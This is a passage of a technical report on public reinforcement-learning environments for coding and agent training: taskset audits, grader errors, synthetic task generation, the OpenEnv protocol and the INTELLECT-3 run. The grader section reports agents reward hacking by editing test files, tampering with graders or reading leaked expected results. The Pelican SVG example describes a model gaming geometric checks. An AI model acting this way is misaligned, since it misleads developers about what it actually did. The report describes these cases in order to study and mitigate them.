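Prime Intellect retried failures up to ten times to separate flaky tasks from broken ones, and ran independent second passes to catch more of the flaky ones. The number of flaky tasks removed by repeated runs depends on the rule for keeping a task. If a correct repair passes half the time, it will almost certainly pass at least once in ten runs, so a rule that accepts any pass would keep the task. A rule that requires every run to pass is stricter, but a task whose tests fail at random 10 per cent of the time would still have an 81 per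 cent chance of passing twice in a row.

| Taskset | Tasks before | Tasks after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego, real issues | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

Altogether, 34,554 of 65,973 tasks (52 per cent) remained. Most of the 56 tasks dropped from R2E-Gym had tests that depended on network access or timing. Multi-SWE lost tasks in two passes using the known solution and in a further check that removed tasks whose graders gave full marks to unchanged code. Such tasks can waste rollouts and also train an agent to do nothing, because an agent that leaves the code alone always gets the reward, while one that tries a repair may break something and get nothing.

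The largest losses were in SWE-rebench V2. Prime Intellect removed whole programming languages because their container images were broken, then dropped tasks with flaky results. It also deleted links to GitHub discussions from the remaining tasks' instructions, since an agent might follow them to the published fix.

The two tasksets that lost the most are also the two that cover many languages, 7 in Multi-SWE and 20 in SWE-rebench V2. The usable public tasks are therefore less varied than the catalogue suggests. Some of the rejected tasks may still work on other machines, because the check tests a task together with the sandbox that runs it.

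Most of the software tasks have no published results of this kind. The five checked versions contain about a sixth of the 198,000 tasks. The two largest tasksets, SWE-smith and OpenSWE, contain another 120,000. Their creators checked them, but as Fu and colleagues found with SWE-rebench, a reference solution that worked for its creators may fail on other machines. For the terminal taskset TMax, Prime Intellect confirmed that all 14,600 sandboxes started and completed their set-up, but that doesn't show that the graders are right.

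### False positives and false negatives

A grader makes a *false positive* when it rewards an attempt that didn't do the task, and a *false negative* when it rejects one that did. The reference-solution check finds only obvious errors of either kind, because it tests the grader on only two attempts, while an agent in training makes thousands of others.

Reward hacking produces false positives. Prime Intellect has seen it in its own training runs, where the agent works in the same sandbox later used to grade it. An agent may edit a test file, tamper with the grading software or find a file that reveals the expected result. R2E-Gym's original images contained readable tests, and Multi-SWE's contained the grading scripts and the test patch. Prime Intellect now hides such files until the agent has finished. The company calls this a mitigation, not a guarantee, since the agent could still alter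 something the grader will use. It plans to grade in a separate sandbox, as Amazon already does. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the company argues that badly specified rewards are only part of the explanation, so better graders alone may not solve the problem.

A repair can also pass the tests without cheating and still be poor work. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had project maintainers review repairs for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or one of five AI models had written each repair. After adjusting for how the same reviewers judged the original human repairs, METR found that many of the AI repairs that passed the tests would not have been accepted. An agent trained only on test results isn't rewarded for fixing the problems the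 maintainers objected to.

False negatives come from tests that are too narrow. A test written for one particular repair may require its exact error message, or a function name that only the maintainer would have chosen. The known solution always passes such a test, because the maintainer wrote the two together, so rerunning it does not reveal the problem. Zhang and colleagues found faults of this sort in 55 per cent of the SWE-Gym tasks they judged, but had to write alternative repairs to do so. Prime Intellect says it is working on "Agentic Judging" to reduce false negatives but has not yet described the method.

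Even small, carefully made tasksets have these faults. Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the 23 in the release, has 89 tasks with human-written solutions. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists repairs to 28 of them. Some had time or memory limits too tight for valid solutions, and some had instructions that didn't match the tests. Nine tasks relied on something on the internet that had changed since release, according to Terminal-Bench (2026). After the repairs, the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 rose by 12.1 per cent, and each task had been solved by at least one agent. People could examine 89 tasks one by one but not 365,000, so a developer who uses the larger stock has to rely on automated audits or accept the errors.

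### General Agent: tasks written by other agents

Every taskset built from code repositories depends on work people have done. In May 2026, Prime Intellect published an environment with tasks invented by language models. The company's *General Agent* (2026) describes two agents, a *synthesizer* that writes tasks and a *solver* that attempts them.

One family of tasks is about a day spa. The synthesizer designed a small database of services, therapists and appointments, along with tools to search it and make bookings. In the easiest task, a customer asks for a Swedish massage with any available therapist. The synthesizer also wrote a grader and a solution, which had to pass the reference-solution check.

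The solver, GPT-5-mini, then attempted the task 20 times. If it succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time, the synthesizer wrote four harder versions, each with a lower target success rate. The harder versions might add a budget, more database entries, irrelevant tools or spelling mistakes in the request. If the success rate missed the target, the synthesizer revised the task and tried again. Over 1,000 copies of the open-weight model GLM-5.1 did this work in parallel for several days and produced 4,504 tasks in 1,040 domains.

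| Difficulty | Target for GPT-5-mini (%) | GPT-5-mini's average (%) | GLM-5.1's average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 80–100 | 92.8 | 96.1 |
| Second | 60–80 | 75.7 | 92.8 |
| Third | 40–60 | 60.1 | 89.5 |
| Fourth | 20–40 | 40.7 | 86.3 |
| Hardest | 0–20 | 25.1 | 79.2 |

The averages for the three hardest levels are slightly above their targets, perhaps partly by chance. A task that the solver can do half the time has about a 25 per cent chance of scoring between 20 and 40 per cent in 20 attempts, and the synthesizer could try repeatedly.

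The graders miss the same kinds of errors as those in other tasksets. The one for Sarah's task checks only for a matching appointment, so an agent that also booked three facials she didn't ask for would pass. One agent wrote both the solution and the grader, which Wang and colleagues deliberately avoided for their desktop tasks. In the hardest spa task, a pregnant customer wants a massage with soft pressure. The accepted answer is a couples massage, because the database lists the prenatal massage as medium pressure. A sensible receptionist would probably ask her before booking, but the agent is instructed not to.

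The company tested the tasks in two training runs. In one, 200 steps of RL raised an open 30-billion-parameter model's average reward from 30 to about 70 per cent on the tasks it was training on. In the other, Prime Intellect trained a 30-billion-parameter base model from Nvidia to imitate 4,417 of GLM-5.1's rollouts. This run gives better evidence that the skills carry over, because the model was tested on two outside benchmarks of tool use. Its score rose from 18.9 to 52.3 per cent on one and from 0.6 to 12.1 per cent on the other, while Nvidia's own post-trained version scored 73.5 and 45.5 per cent. Some of the gain probably came from learning how to write a tool call, since the base model had had no post-training.

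With General Agent, the supply of tasks depends less on contributors and more on inference. Calibrating the accepted tasks alone took at least 90,000 attempts by GPT-5-mini (4,504 × 20), and the company generated another 200,000 with GLM-5.1 to measure how hard the tasks were for a stronger model. These attempts don't update any weights, so the draft treaty's definition of a training run would probably not cover them. A developer under a compute cap could therefore use unrestricted inference to find tasks of the right difficulty, and waste fewer of the rollouts that count toward the cap.

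The tasks are not yet much use for training strong models. GLM-5.1 solves the median task on the hardest level 98 per cent of the time, so in most groups of attempts at such a task, every attempt would succeed and the model would learn nothing. Prime Intellect plans to generate harder tasks by starting from the current hardest ones and using a stronger solver. It also plans to train the synthesizer and solver together. The published collection is fixed, although Prime Intellect calls the environment "self-evolving".

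## OpenEnv: a common protocol between environments and trainers

Prime Intellect writes its packages for its own library, verifiers. A developer who trains with other software has to connect each package to it separately, which brings back part of the problem Gym solved for games. OpenEnv is meant to solve this with a *protocol*, a fixed set of messages that any training library can exchange with any environment.

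### From two companies to a foundation

Meta's PyTorch team and Hugging Face launched OpenEnv on 23 October 2025. In their announcement, *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (Hugging Face, 2025), they presented a draft specification and a hub for sharing environments, and asked other developers to comment on the specification.

On 8 June 2026, the founders handed coordination to a committee. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) names nine members: Meta-PyTorch, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Prime Intellect, Reflection, Unsloth, Modal, Mercor and Fleet AI. Microsoft joined later. On 22 October 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) adopted the project. The Linux Foundation had formed this body in December 2025 to look after shared standards for agents, with founding contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI.

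Ownership matters because a protocol is only useful if competitors adopt it, and a company that sells training services has little reason to build on a format that a rival can change at will. OpenEnv's format can still change, though. Its documentation describes the project as experimental and warns of bugs and changes to functions, so a team should use the same version throughout a training run.

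### A client, a server and a trainer

An OpenEnv environment runs as a server inside a container. The training side uses a small client program, which opens a connection and calls Gym's `reset` and `step`, plus `state` for details such as the number of steps so far. Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) shows how this works for Calendar Gym, an imitation of an office calendar system that Turing, a company that supplies training data, built for OpenEnv. In simplified form:

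```python
with MCPEnvClient(base_url="http://localhost:8004") as env:
    env.reset()
    result = env.step(MCPAction(
        action_type="ToolCallAction",
        tool_name="calendars_list",
        arguments={},
    ))
```

The server runs the tool and returns the user's calendars, a reward and a signal showing whether the episode has ended. Each session has its own database, so a hundred agents can practise at once.

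The trainer is a separate program. In TRL, Hugging Face's training library, the developer writes a short class that wraps the client, and the trainer offers the class's functions to the model as tools. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* describes how the trainer also acts as the harness, passing tool calls to the environment and results back to the model. When the attempt ends, a reward function in the training script reads the score. The environment doesn't need access to the model's weights, so it can run on a separate machine.

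Some environments also offer their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that many agents use to call outside software. The trainer still starts and ends episodes through OpenEnv, and the agent can call the same tools after training.

The June announcement describes OpenEnv as "a protocol layer, not a reward framework". Every step returns a numerical reward, but the environment's author or the developer decides what it measures. Turing's example code, which complies with the protocol, gives 1 point for a successful tool call and 0.2 for acting within the first few steps, and deducts 0.1 for creating a new event, to discourage needless ones. Early on, listing the calendars therefore earns 1.2 points and booking a meeting earns 1.1, even if the user asked for a meeting. A trainer that added up the rewards from all steps would teach an agent to list calendars again and again.

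*GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) introduces another Gym-like interface for language models, but also supplies tasks in seven categories, including mathematics, text games and terminal work, with built-in rewards and tools that developers can add to any task. Liu, Sims and colleagues connected GEM to five training libraries and got similar learning curves from all five. GEM runs as a library in the developer's own program, whereas OpenEnv puts each environment behind a server. GEM also keeps Gymnasium's separate signals for a finished task and a time limit, while OpenEnv returns to a single signal for both. Using a single signal matters little for GRPO but can cause errors in algorithms that estimate the value of a state. *GEM* also reports that small differences in grading code changed mathematics scores substantially, a problem that a common message format doesn't solve.

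### Models and harnesses from different makers

OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to use their own harnesses, Codex and Claude Code. A developer using open components may combine a model from Alibaba, a harness from a volunteer project and tasks from a university, so the model may never have been trained with that harness's tools. The harness can make a large difference. According to traeai, a news aggregator, Hugging Face reported that the same model scored 62 per cent in one harness and 33 per cent in another.

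Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OpenForgeRL*, measured how well training in one harness carries over to others. They started from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and used everyday tasks such as reading email and updating a help-desk ticket. The model first imitated a stronger model's successful attempts and then trained with GRPO on eight B200 chips. One version practised only in ZeroClaw, a light harness. Another practised the same tasks in ZeroClaw, the more elaborate OpenClaw and Codex. The table shows the percentage of test tasks each solved on the first attempt:

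| Training | Tested in ZeroClaw | Tested in OpenClaw | Tested in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| In ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| In all three | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

Training in ZeroClaw added 13.5 points in ZeroClaw itself, but only 3.3 in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex. The OpenClaw gain was about a third of what the model gained there after training in OpenClaw, and the Codex gain was about a quarter of what it gained there after training in Codex. A team that trains an agent in a simplified harness and then deploys it in Codex could therefore lose most of the benefit.

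Part of the gap may come from the test, because OpenClaw and Codex don't easily accept custom tools. Yu and colleagues described the test's tools in instruction files instead, and the model may mainly have learned to use tools described this way. The result is still encouraging for a developer with limited compute, because the second version needed no extra tasks. It also needed about the same number of rollouts, since Yu and colleagues paired each task with one harness, although some rollouts took more compute because OpenClaw's prompts are much longer.

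A remedy that needs less compute is a *harness adapter*, a LoRA adapter trained by RL inside one harness. *Harness Adapters for All, Now!* (Burtenshaw and Younes B, 2026) describes adapters that fit the open-weight model Inkling 2 Mini to six harnesses. PyTorchKR's *Inkling 2 Mini 하네스 어댑터 6종 공개* (2026) summarises the results. On tasks that the model solved both with and without the adapter, all six adapters shortened the model's output by 14 to 45 per cent. Four adapters clearly raised accuracy on one or two measures, while the other two did not clearly raise it on any. With the harness pi, the accuracy gain appeared under a one-hour time limit but not under a four-hour one, which suggests that the adapter mostly saved the model time.

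With a different model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, and a limited output budget, lowering the untrained model's reasoning effort worked at least as well as an adapter trained at the highest effort. PyTorchKR notes that the original post puts the cost of training an adapter for a 1.7-billion-parameter model at about $10, but that the recipe needs two H200 chips for about 48 hours at $10 an hour for the pair, which comes to $480.

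### Finding Bob's project calendar

One Calendar Gym task is to give Alice access to Bob's project calendar. The agent has more than 25 tools for reading and changing calendars, events and permissions. If the instruction includes the calendar's identifier, `bob-projects`, the agent can pass it straight to the permission tool. With only the description "Bob's project calendar", the agent first has to list the calendars and choose `bob-projects` over `bob-development` and `bob-personal`.

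Turing reports that agents completed 89 per cent of tasks that gave explicit identifiers and 41 per cent of tasks that used natural descriptions. Agents used the first match without checking it, looked up the same calendar repeatedly or invented identifiers. In a separate analysis of 500 failed tool calls, the agent chose the wrong tool in 23 per cent, and in 51 per cent it chose the right tool but supplied wrong arguments, such as the role "admin" where the system expects "owner". Turing does not name the models or give the number of tasks behind the success rates, so the rates are better evidence of how much explicit identifiers help than of any model's ability.

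The wording also changes the value of the task for RL. Suppose that every task has the average success rate and the model makes eight attempts at each:

- with identifiers: 0.89⁸ ≈ 39 per cent of groups succeed every time and teach nothing
- with descriptions: 0.59⁸ + 0.41⁸ ≈ 1.5 per cent of groups have identical results

The same server, tools and database can therefore waste two rollouts in five or almost none, depending on how the author phrases the request.

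The grader is a database query that counts the entries making Alice a writer or an owner of `bob-projects` and passes the attempt if there is exactly one. Like OSWorld's graders, it does little to catch needless damage. It would pass an agent that makes Alice an owner when she only needed to edit, or that also gives her access to Bob's personal calendar.

### A bicycle without a pelican

In the maintainers' other example, OpenEnv's *Pelican SVG Environment*, a model draws a pelican riding a bicycle by writing an SVG file, which describes a picture in text as shapes and coordinates. The model never sees the result. The environment scores the drawing in three stages. It first rejects cheats, such as a pasted photograph or a text label naming the animal. It then runs seven geometric checks for features such as two wheels of similar size, something joining them and a rider above. Finally, a vision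 model describes the picture and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The geometric checks make up 35 per cent of the reward and the vision model's judgment 65 per cent, but if the vision model is switched off, the geometric checks make up the whole reward.

The maintainers trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 80 steps per run, then scored 24 new drawings from each trained model with the judge on:

| | Geometry score | Judge's score | Drawings rejected |
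|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (five measurements) | 0.374 on average | 0.005 on average | 3 to 13 |
| Trained on geometry alone (two runs) | 0.619 and 0.643 | 0.008 and 0.014 | 1 and 2 |
| Trained with the judge (one run) | 0.321 | 0.002 | 11 |

The models trained on geometry learned to write valid files and draw bicycle-like shapes, but not to draw a bird. Two equal circles, a bar between them and a blob on top pass all seven checks, so a developer who looked only at the reward curve would have seen a successful run. OpenEnv's documentation says the model did not subvert its objective, because no part of the reward depended on drawing a bird. But the model raised its score without following the instruction, which many researchers would call reward hacking.

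Adding the judge did not help. The model almost never drew anything the judge would credit, so the judge's part of the score rarely differed within a group. The maintainers also say that the judge diluted the geometry score, but this is doubtful under the standard GRPO formula, because multiplying every reward in a group by 0.35 also multiplies the standard deviation by 0.35 and leaves the advantages unchanged. There was only one judged run, so its failure to improve even on geometry may be due to chance or to some other setting.

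The same judge gave a score above zero to 138 of 139 drawings by frontier models. The maintainers advise measuring how often the starting model earns any reward before paying for training. Two vision models acting as judges gave the same drawing 0.64 and 0.88, so scores from the same environment are comparable only if the judge is the same.

### What a small team saves

A team that writes one OpenEnv environment can use it with several training libraries. OpenEnv's project page lists TRL, torchforge, Unsloth, SkyRL, ART and Oumi, most with a worked example. OpenEnv also provides ready-made code for handling connections and for packaging and publishing the environment. This may save weeks for a small team without a dedicated engineer.

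Most of the examples are small, such as blackjack, the number puzzle 2048 and the word game Wordle. In Hugging Face's Wordle example, a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved but could not win consistently, while a 20-billion-parameter model using much more compute could. The examples show that the connections between environments and trainers work, but are weak evidence that developers use them to train capable agents.

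OpenEnv also has competitors, so a team may still have to write code to connect an environment to a trainer. TRL accepts two other environment systems, OpenReward and Harbor, in the same way as OpenEnv. Prime Intellect sits on OpenEnv's committee, but according to AI Engineer's account of Brown's talk, its redesigned verifiers library supports Harbor fully and OpenEnv only in an early test version. Yu and colleagues built on a different shared service, *Orchard* (2026). *Agent Lightning* (Potts, 2026) presents Microsoft's own framework for training inside existing harnesses.

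Developers still have to run the environments themselves. By default, an OpenEnv server accepts one session at a time, but a trainer opens a session for each attempt it runs in parallel. A batch of 64 attempts therefore needs 64 sessions. Free public servers may not allow that many, so Hugging Face tells developers to make their own copy.

Developers still have to do most of the work on the task itself. HuggingEnvs' *how to turn a game into an rl environment the technical intuition*, an account of building a geography game, reports that two of three image sources proved unusable for training and that the first reward was wrong. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes another project, in which the model painted watercolours by writing code. When the scoring program timed out, it returned zero, as if the painting were bad. The developer changed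 the code to return no score and left those attempts out of the group.

OpenEnv's validation command would not have caught this, because it checks that a package follows the interface but doesn't check whether its scores are right. In June, the committee planned an automatic test of an environment's quality and of how much models learn from it. Until such a test works, a team that downloads a stranger's environment has to run the reference-solution check itself and read some of the attempts.

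## INTELLECT-3: public environments with a large cluster

In November 2025, Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-3, a model it had trained with RL using only environments that anyone can download. The company had 512 H200 chips for the project, so the run shows what a developer with plenty of compute can do with public environments. The model has 106 billion parameters but uses about 12 billion of them for each token, so it takes less compute to run than its size suggests (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, *INTELLECT-3*, 2025).

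Prime Intellect started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a pre-trained model with open weights from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai had also post-trained this base model and released the result as GLM-4.5-Air. INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air share their pre-training, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of a public post-training recipe against Z.ai's own. According to the launch announcement, *INTELLECT-3*, Prime Intellect published the weights, the training software prime-rl, the datasets and all the environments.

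### The environment mix

| Environment | Tasks for RL | What the model does | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 21,200 | Gives one answer | Rules, then a judge model |
| Code | 8,600 | Writes one Python program | Up to 15 test cases |
| Science | 29,300 | Gives one answer | Rules and a judge model |
| Logic | 11,600 | Solves one of 29 kinds of puzzle | Rules for each kind |
| Web research | 2,200 | Searches and reads web pages | Right or wrong answer |
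| Software engineering | Not stated | Repairs a repository in up to 200 turns | The project's tests |

Only the web research and software engineering environments are agentic. In the others, the model mostly reads a question, reasons at length and replies once. Of the 72,900 tasks with a published count, 97 per cent are single-turn. That count excludes software engineering, for which Prime Intellect hosted over 20,000 repository images. If each image held one task, about 24 per cent of all tasks would be agentic. The agentic share of the training is unknown, because Senghaas and colleagues tuned the mixture during the run and did not publish the proportions.

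The rule-based grader for mathematics rejected a noticeable number of correct answers, so a 7-billion-parameter judge model rechecked every answer the grader had marked wrong. This reduces false negatives, but it can also add false positives, and it can't remove existing ones because accepted answers were not rechecked.

In the web research environment, the model searches Google through Serper, an outside service. A developer who downloads the environment still depends on that service and on the live web. To check that the environment worked, Senghaas and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate 884 example trajectories and then ran 122 steps of RL with 512 rollouts each. The model's average reward rose, which shows that a small model can learn from the environment, though the reward was measured on training questions, not on a separate test.

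All the training environments named in the paper are under Prime Intellect's own account on its Environments Hub, and they mostly repackage older public datasets. The mathematics problems come from four earlier collections, and the web questions come from Z.ai. INTELLECT-3 used only a small fraction of the more than 500 environments already on the Hub. The run is therefore good evidence that public tasks are useful after a skilled team has selected and repackaged them, but it provides no evidence about environments uploaded by strangers.

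### Generating and learning at the same time

With prime-rl, generation and learning run on separate chips. During RL, 44 servers with eight H200s each generated rollouts, and 16 such servers updated the weights. A small program on an ordinary processor, the *orchestrator*, passed tasks to the first group, sent scored rollouts to the second, and returned the new weights to the first. SemiAnalysis, a research company, concluded from its own experiments that an RL system's efficiency depends mainly on matching the speeds of generation and learning, so the ratio of servers between the two groups matters.

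Each step used 256 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or 4,096 rollouts. Some rollouts take much longer than others, and in a simple design, most of the chips would sit idle until the slowest rollout finished. The orchestrator instead starts a new group of attempts whenever an earlier group finishes. When new weights are ready, the generating servers pause, load them and continue the same rollouts, so the beginning of a rollout may come from an older version of the model than its end. A step took about 1,500 seconds with these mid-rollout updates and more than twice as long without them.

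This speed creates a mathematical problem, because the learning software has to update one version of the model using text that another version produced. Even with identical weights, the two sides can assign noticeably different probabilities to the same token, since they run different software. Senghaas and colleagues found that the mismatch could crash a run several days in. They therefore compute a ratio for every token:

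k = probability in the learning software ÷ probability when generated

The token's contribution to the update is multiplied by k if k is between 0.5 and 5, and by zero otherwise. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model produced it. If the learning software gives it a probability of 0.15, the ratio k is 1.5, so its contribution is multiplied by 1.5. If the learning software gives it 0.60, k is 6, so its contribution is multiplied by zero. The orchestrator also discards any rollout that spans more than eight versions of the weights.

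To save rollouts, Senghaas and colleagues filtered tasks by difficulty. Before training, they had a small Qwen model attempt most of the questions 8 or 16 times and used the results to remove easy ones. During RL, the software stopped using any task that the model solved on all 16 attempts, and discarded any group of attempts that all failed or all succeeded. For a task with a 2 per cent success rate, every attempt fails in about 72 per cent of groups of 16, compared with 85 per cent of groups of eight, but each failed group of 16 uses twice as many rollouts.

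Prime Intellect also ran into limits in standard software when it used many servers. The usual way of spreading one model's generation over several servers soon stopped getting faster as servers were added, so the team ran each server independently and divided the tasks among them. Moving some intermediate results from the accelerators to ordinary memory raised the longest usable training sequence from 48,000 to 72,000 tokens. A developer who downloads prime-rl gets these improvements free and can use them at a smaller scale. *PRIME-RL* demonstrates the software with a 32-billion-parameter model and 24 H200 chips.

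### Four thousand sandboxes

The single-turn code problems alone needed over 4,000 sandboxes at once to run the test cases. Senghaas and colleagues first tried Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers. In a standard set-up, every command passes through one central service, which records it in a database. With thousands of sandboxes running, each command took up to 2.5 seconds, even when the code itself ran in milliseconds. At that speed, a repair with 200 commands would wait more than eight minutes, a third of the time a whole training step took.

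Their replacement sends commands straight to the sandbox. It starts a container before the full image has arrived and fetches the rest in the background, so a new sandbox is ready in under ten seconds. It is also designed to run 256 sandboxes on each server, because most of them are idle at any moment. At that density, 4,000 sandboxes fit on 16 servers.

Prime Intellect does not list the sandbox system among the parts it has open-sourced, but offers it as a cloud service. A team that wants to repeat the run has to rent those sandboxes, rent similar ones elsewhere or solve the same engineering problems again. When a sandbox failed during the run, the software left the model's attempt out of the update instead of scoring it as zero. This avoided the fault that spoiled the rewards in the OpenEnv watercolour project.

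### What imitation did and what RL added

Senghaas and colleagues ran two stages of SFT before RL. The first used public reasoning and conversation data, most of it generated by the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1-0528. The second added examples of tool use and software repair. These included 38,400 examples that DeepSeek-R1-0528 had produced in environments from the Hub, so the environments supplied data for SFT as well as RL.

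The datasets for the first stage contain about 217 billion tokens, while the sources added for the agentic stage contain 3.3 billion. It is unclear how much of the first-stage data was used in training. In *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report*, the November version of the paper, the first-stage chart ends near 1,400 steps. At 33 million tokens per step, that is about 46 billion tokens, or a fifth of the listed data.

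The same version has charts of test scores over about 600 steps of RL. Because the scores generally rise, the lowest values marked on the charts give a rough idea of how good the model was when RL began. All figures are percentages:

| Test | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3, near the start of RL | INTELLECT-3, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 84.6 | about 86 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 82.0 | about 85 | 88.0 |
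| LiveCodeBench v6 (short programs) | 61.5 | about 66 | 69.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.3 | about 72 | 74.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (many subjects) | 13.3 | about 11 | 14.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 73.9 | not charted | 81.9 |

After RL, INTELLECT-3 scored higher than GLM-4.5-Air on all six tests. It was apparently already ahead on both mathematics tests and on LiveCodeBench before RL. RL added roughly two to five points per test. On GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, the model seems to have started slightly behind, and RL moved it ahead.

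Some of these gains are small. Each AIME test has 30 problems, so a three-point gain on AIME 2025 is about one more problem solved. The scores were still rising when RL stopped, and Senghaas and colleagues expected a longer run to raise them further. But a developer with only enough compute for the SFT would have had most of this result, at least on these tests.

The SFT model also seems to have outscored its teacher, DeepSeek-R1-0528. The teacher scored 73.4 per cent on AIME 2025 in Prime Intellect's tests, while INTELLECT-3 scored about 85 per cent when RL began. The base model may have had abilities that the teacher lacked, or the test set-up may have put the teacher at a disadvantage.

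INTELLECT-3 was competitive with other open models of its size but not the best on every test, although Senghaas and colleagues write that it beats them "across the board". Small differences in testing can change a ranking. In the November version of the paper, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B scored 70.0 on GPQA, behind INTELLECT-3. In the later version it scored 77.3, which puts it ahead, and it also leads by 0.6 points on LiveCodeBench.

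### Weak scores on agentic tests

The paper's introduction also claims better results than much larger open models on "reasoning and agentic benchmarks", but none of its six tests is agentic. In each one, the model gives an answer or a short program in a single reply. Z.ai designed the GLM-4.5 models for tool use and coding as well as reasoning, so the comparison leaves out much of what Z.ai's own post-training was for.

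Independent results are much less favourable. LLMBase's *INTELLECT-3*, a directory entry, lists scores from the tester Artificial Analysis of 9.1 per cent on Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of command-line tasks, and 26.6 per cent on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. BazaarLink, which resells access to models, gives medians of 14 and 46 per cent for the models it compares. These include models from 2026, so a model from 2025 would probably fall below the median. The scores show that INTELLECT-3 was not a strong agent, despite its strong results in mathematics and short programs. Telling whether the public recipe was worse than Z.ai's for agents would require GLM-4.5-Air's scores on the same tests.

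This fits the training mix. Prime Intellect had the software and tens of thousands of images to train on long repository tasks, but the published results measure only single-turn skills. They support the conclusion that public environments were enough to match or beat a company's own post-training on reasoning tests. They don't establish whether the same is true for agentic work, even though the run was described as a test of agent training.

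### What the run cost

Prime Intellect used its 512 chips for two months, including trial runs. If they ran all the time, that comes to about 750,000 chip-hours. The final RL run accounts for a modest part of this:

- duration: 600 steps × 1,500 seconds = 250 hours, or a little over ten days
- compute: 250 hours × 480 chips = 120,000 chip-hours
- rollouts: 600 × 4,096 ≈ 2.5 million

The company has not published a price for the run, but its later work allows an estimate. Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* describes training the much larger GLM-5 on software tasks with 28 H200 servers, at under five minutes per step. Brown puts the cost of training the same model at $50,000 for 1,000 steps over about three days, which implies about $3 per chip-hour if he had a similar cluster in mind. At that price, the final RL run would cost about $360,000 and the whole two months about $2.2 million. Most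 of the difference went to SFT, experiments and any idle time. A team that copies the finished recipe can save a lot of money by skipping many of the experiments, but that saving has little to do with environments.

None of this includes the work of making the starting model, which Prime Intellect could download from Z.ai for free. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes a base model of similar size (120 billion parameters, with 12 billion in use per token) that Nvidia pre-trained on 25 trillion tokens, over 100 times as many as in all of INTELLECT-3's listed SFT data. Without comparable work by Z.ai, Prime Intellect would have had no model to train in its environments.

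### After INTELLECT-3

Prime Intellect had promised further training with more agentic environments. Its model card *INTELLECT-3.1* (2025) describes the result, a version of INTELLECT-3 with additional RL on mathematics, coding, software engineering and agentic tasks. The environments are again public, and the licences allow almost any use. But the card doesn't report how much compute was used, and it gives no test scores to show whether the extra training fixed the weakness on agentic tests.

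Prime Intellect's *Latest Updates* lists no newer INTELLECT model for the first half of 2026. The company did publish training runs on other companies' models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3. In July 2026, it described training GLM-4.5-Air on the public Scale-SWE tasks with six H200 servers in two days. The run used about 2,300 chip-hours, a fiftieth of INTELLECT-3's RL run, and would cost roughly $7,000 at the same estimated price. The company reports that the training made the model a stronger and more efficient coding agent. The run started from the version that Z.ai had already post-trained, so its low cost depends even more on another company's work than INTELLECT-3's did.

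The software had also become more efficient. In the GLM-5 set-up, 224 chips completed 256 rollouts in under five minutes, or about 14 per chip-hour. INTELLECT-3's cluster completed about 20 per chip-hour, but its model was roughly an eighth of the size and many of its tasks were single-turn questions. GLM-5's rollouts were all software tasks of up to 131,000 tokens. Prime Intellect attributes the gain mainly to faster generation, achieved for example by using lower-precision arithmetic and by using separate chips to read long tool outputs and to write replies.

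Prime Intellect also chose a downloaded model for its own large agent project. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how over 2,000 agents spent two weeks rewriting the company's coding agent in Rust. They used more than 10,000 sandboxes, over twice as many as INTELLECT-3's code training used, and over 200 billion tokens, all from Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

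## DeepSWE and SERA: coding agents on small budgets

Few laboratories could run 512 chips for two months, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-3. Two smaller projects trained coding agents for about $2,000 to $20,000, both starting from Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-32B. DeepSWE, released in July 2025, used only RL on public repository tasks. SERA, released in January 2026, used only imitation of a stronger model, with no tests to check whether that model's work was correct. SERA cost less and scored higher, so a developer on a small budget may not need graded tasks.

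### DeepSWE: six days of RL

In *DeepSWE* (2025), Together AI, which rents out chips, describes a joint project with a research team called Agentica. The two teams trained Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks for six days on 64 H100 chips. They left out tasks from projects that also appear in SWE-bench Verified.

At each training step, the model attempted 64 tasks eight times each, which required 512 containers at once. Parallel experiments raised the number of containers into the thousands, which crashed Docker. The team then spread the containers over a cluster that could grow beyond 1,000 processor cores. A patch earned a reward of 1 if it passed a selection of the project's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise.

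The training software ignored any attempt that ran out of time, steps or context, even if the patch was correct. An agent may fix the bug in its first ten steps and then edit unrelated files until it reaches the limit. Rewarding the whole attempt would also reinforce those unrelated edits. In experiments with a smaller model, ignoring such attempts prevented or delayed a collapse in rewards.

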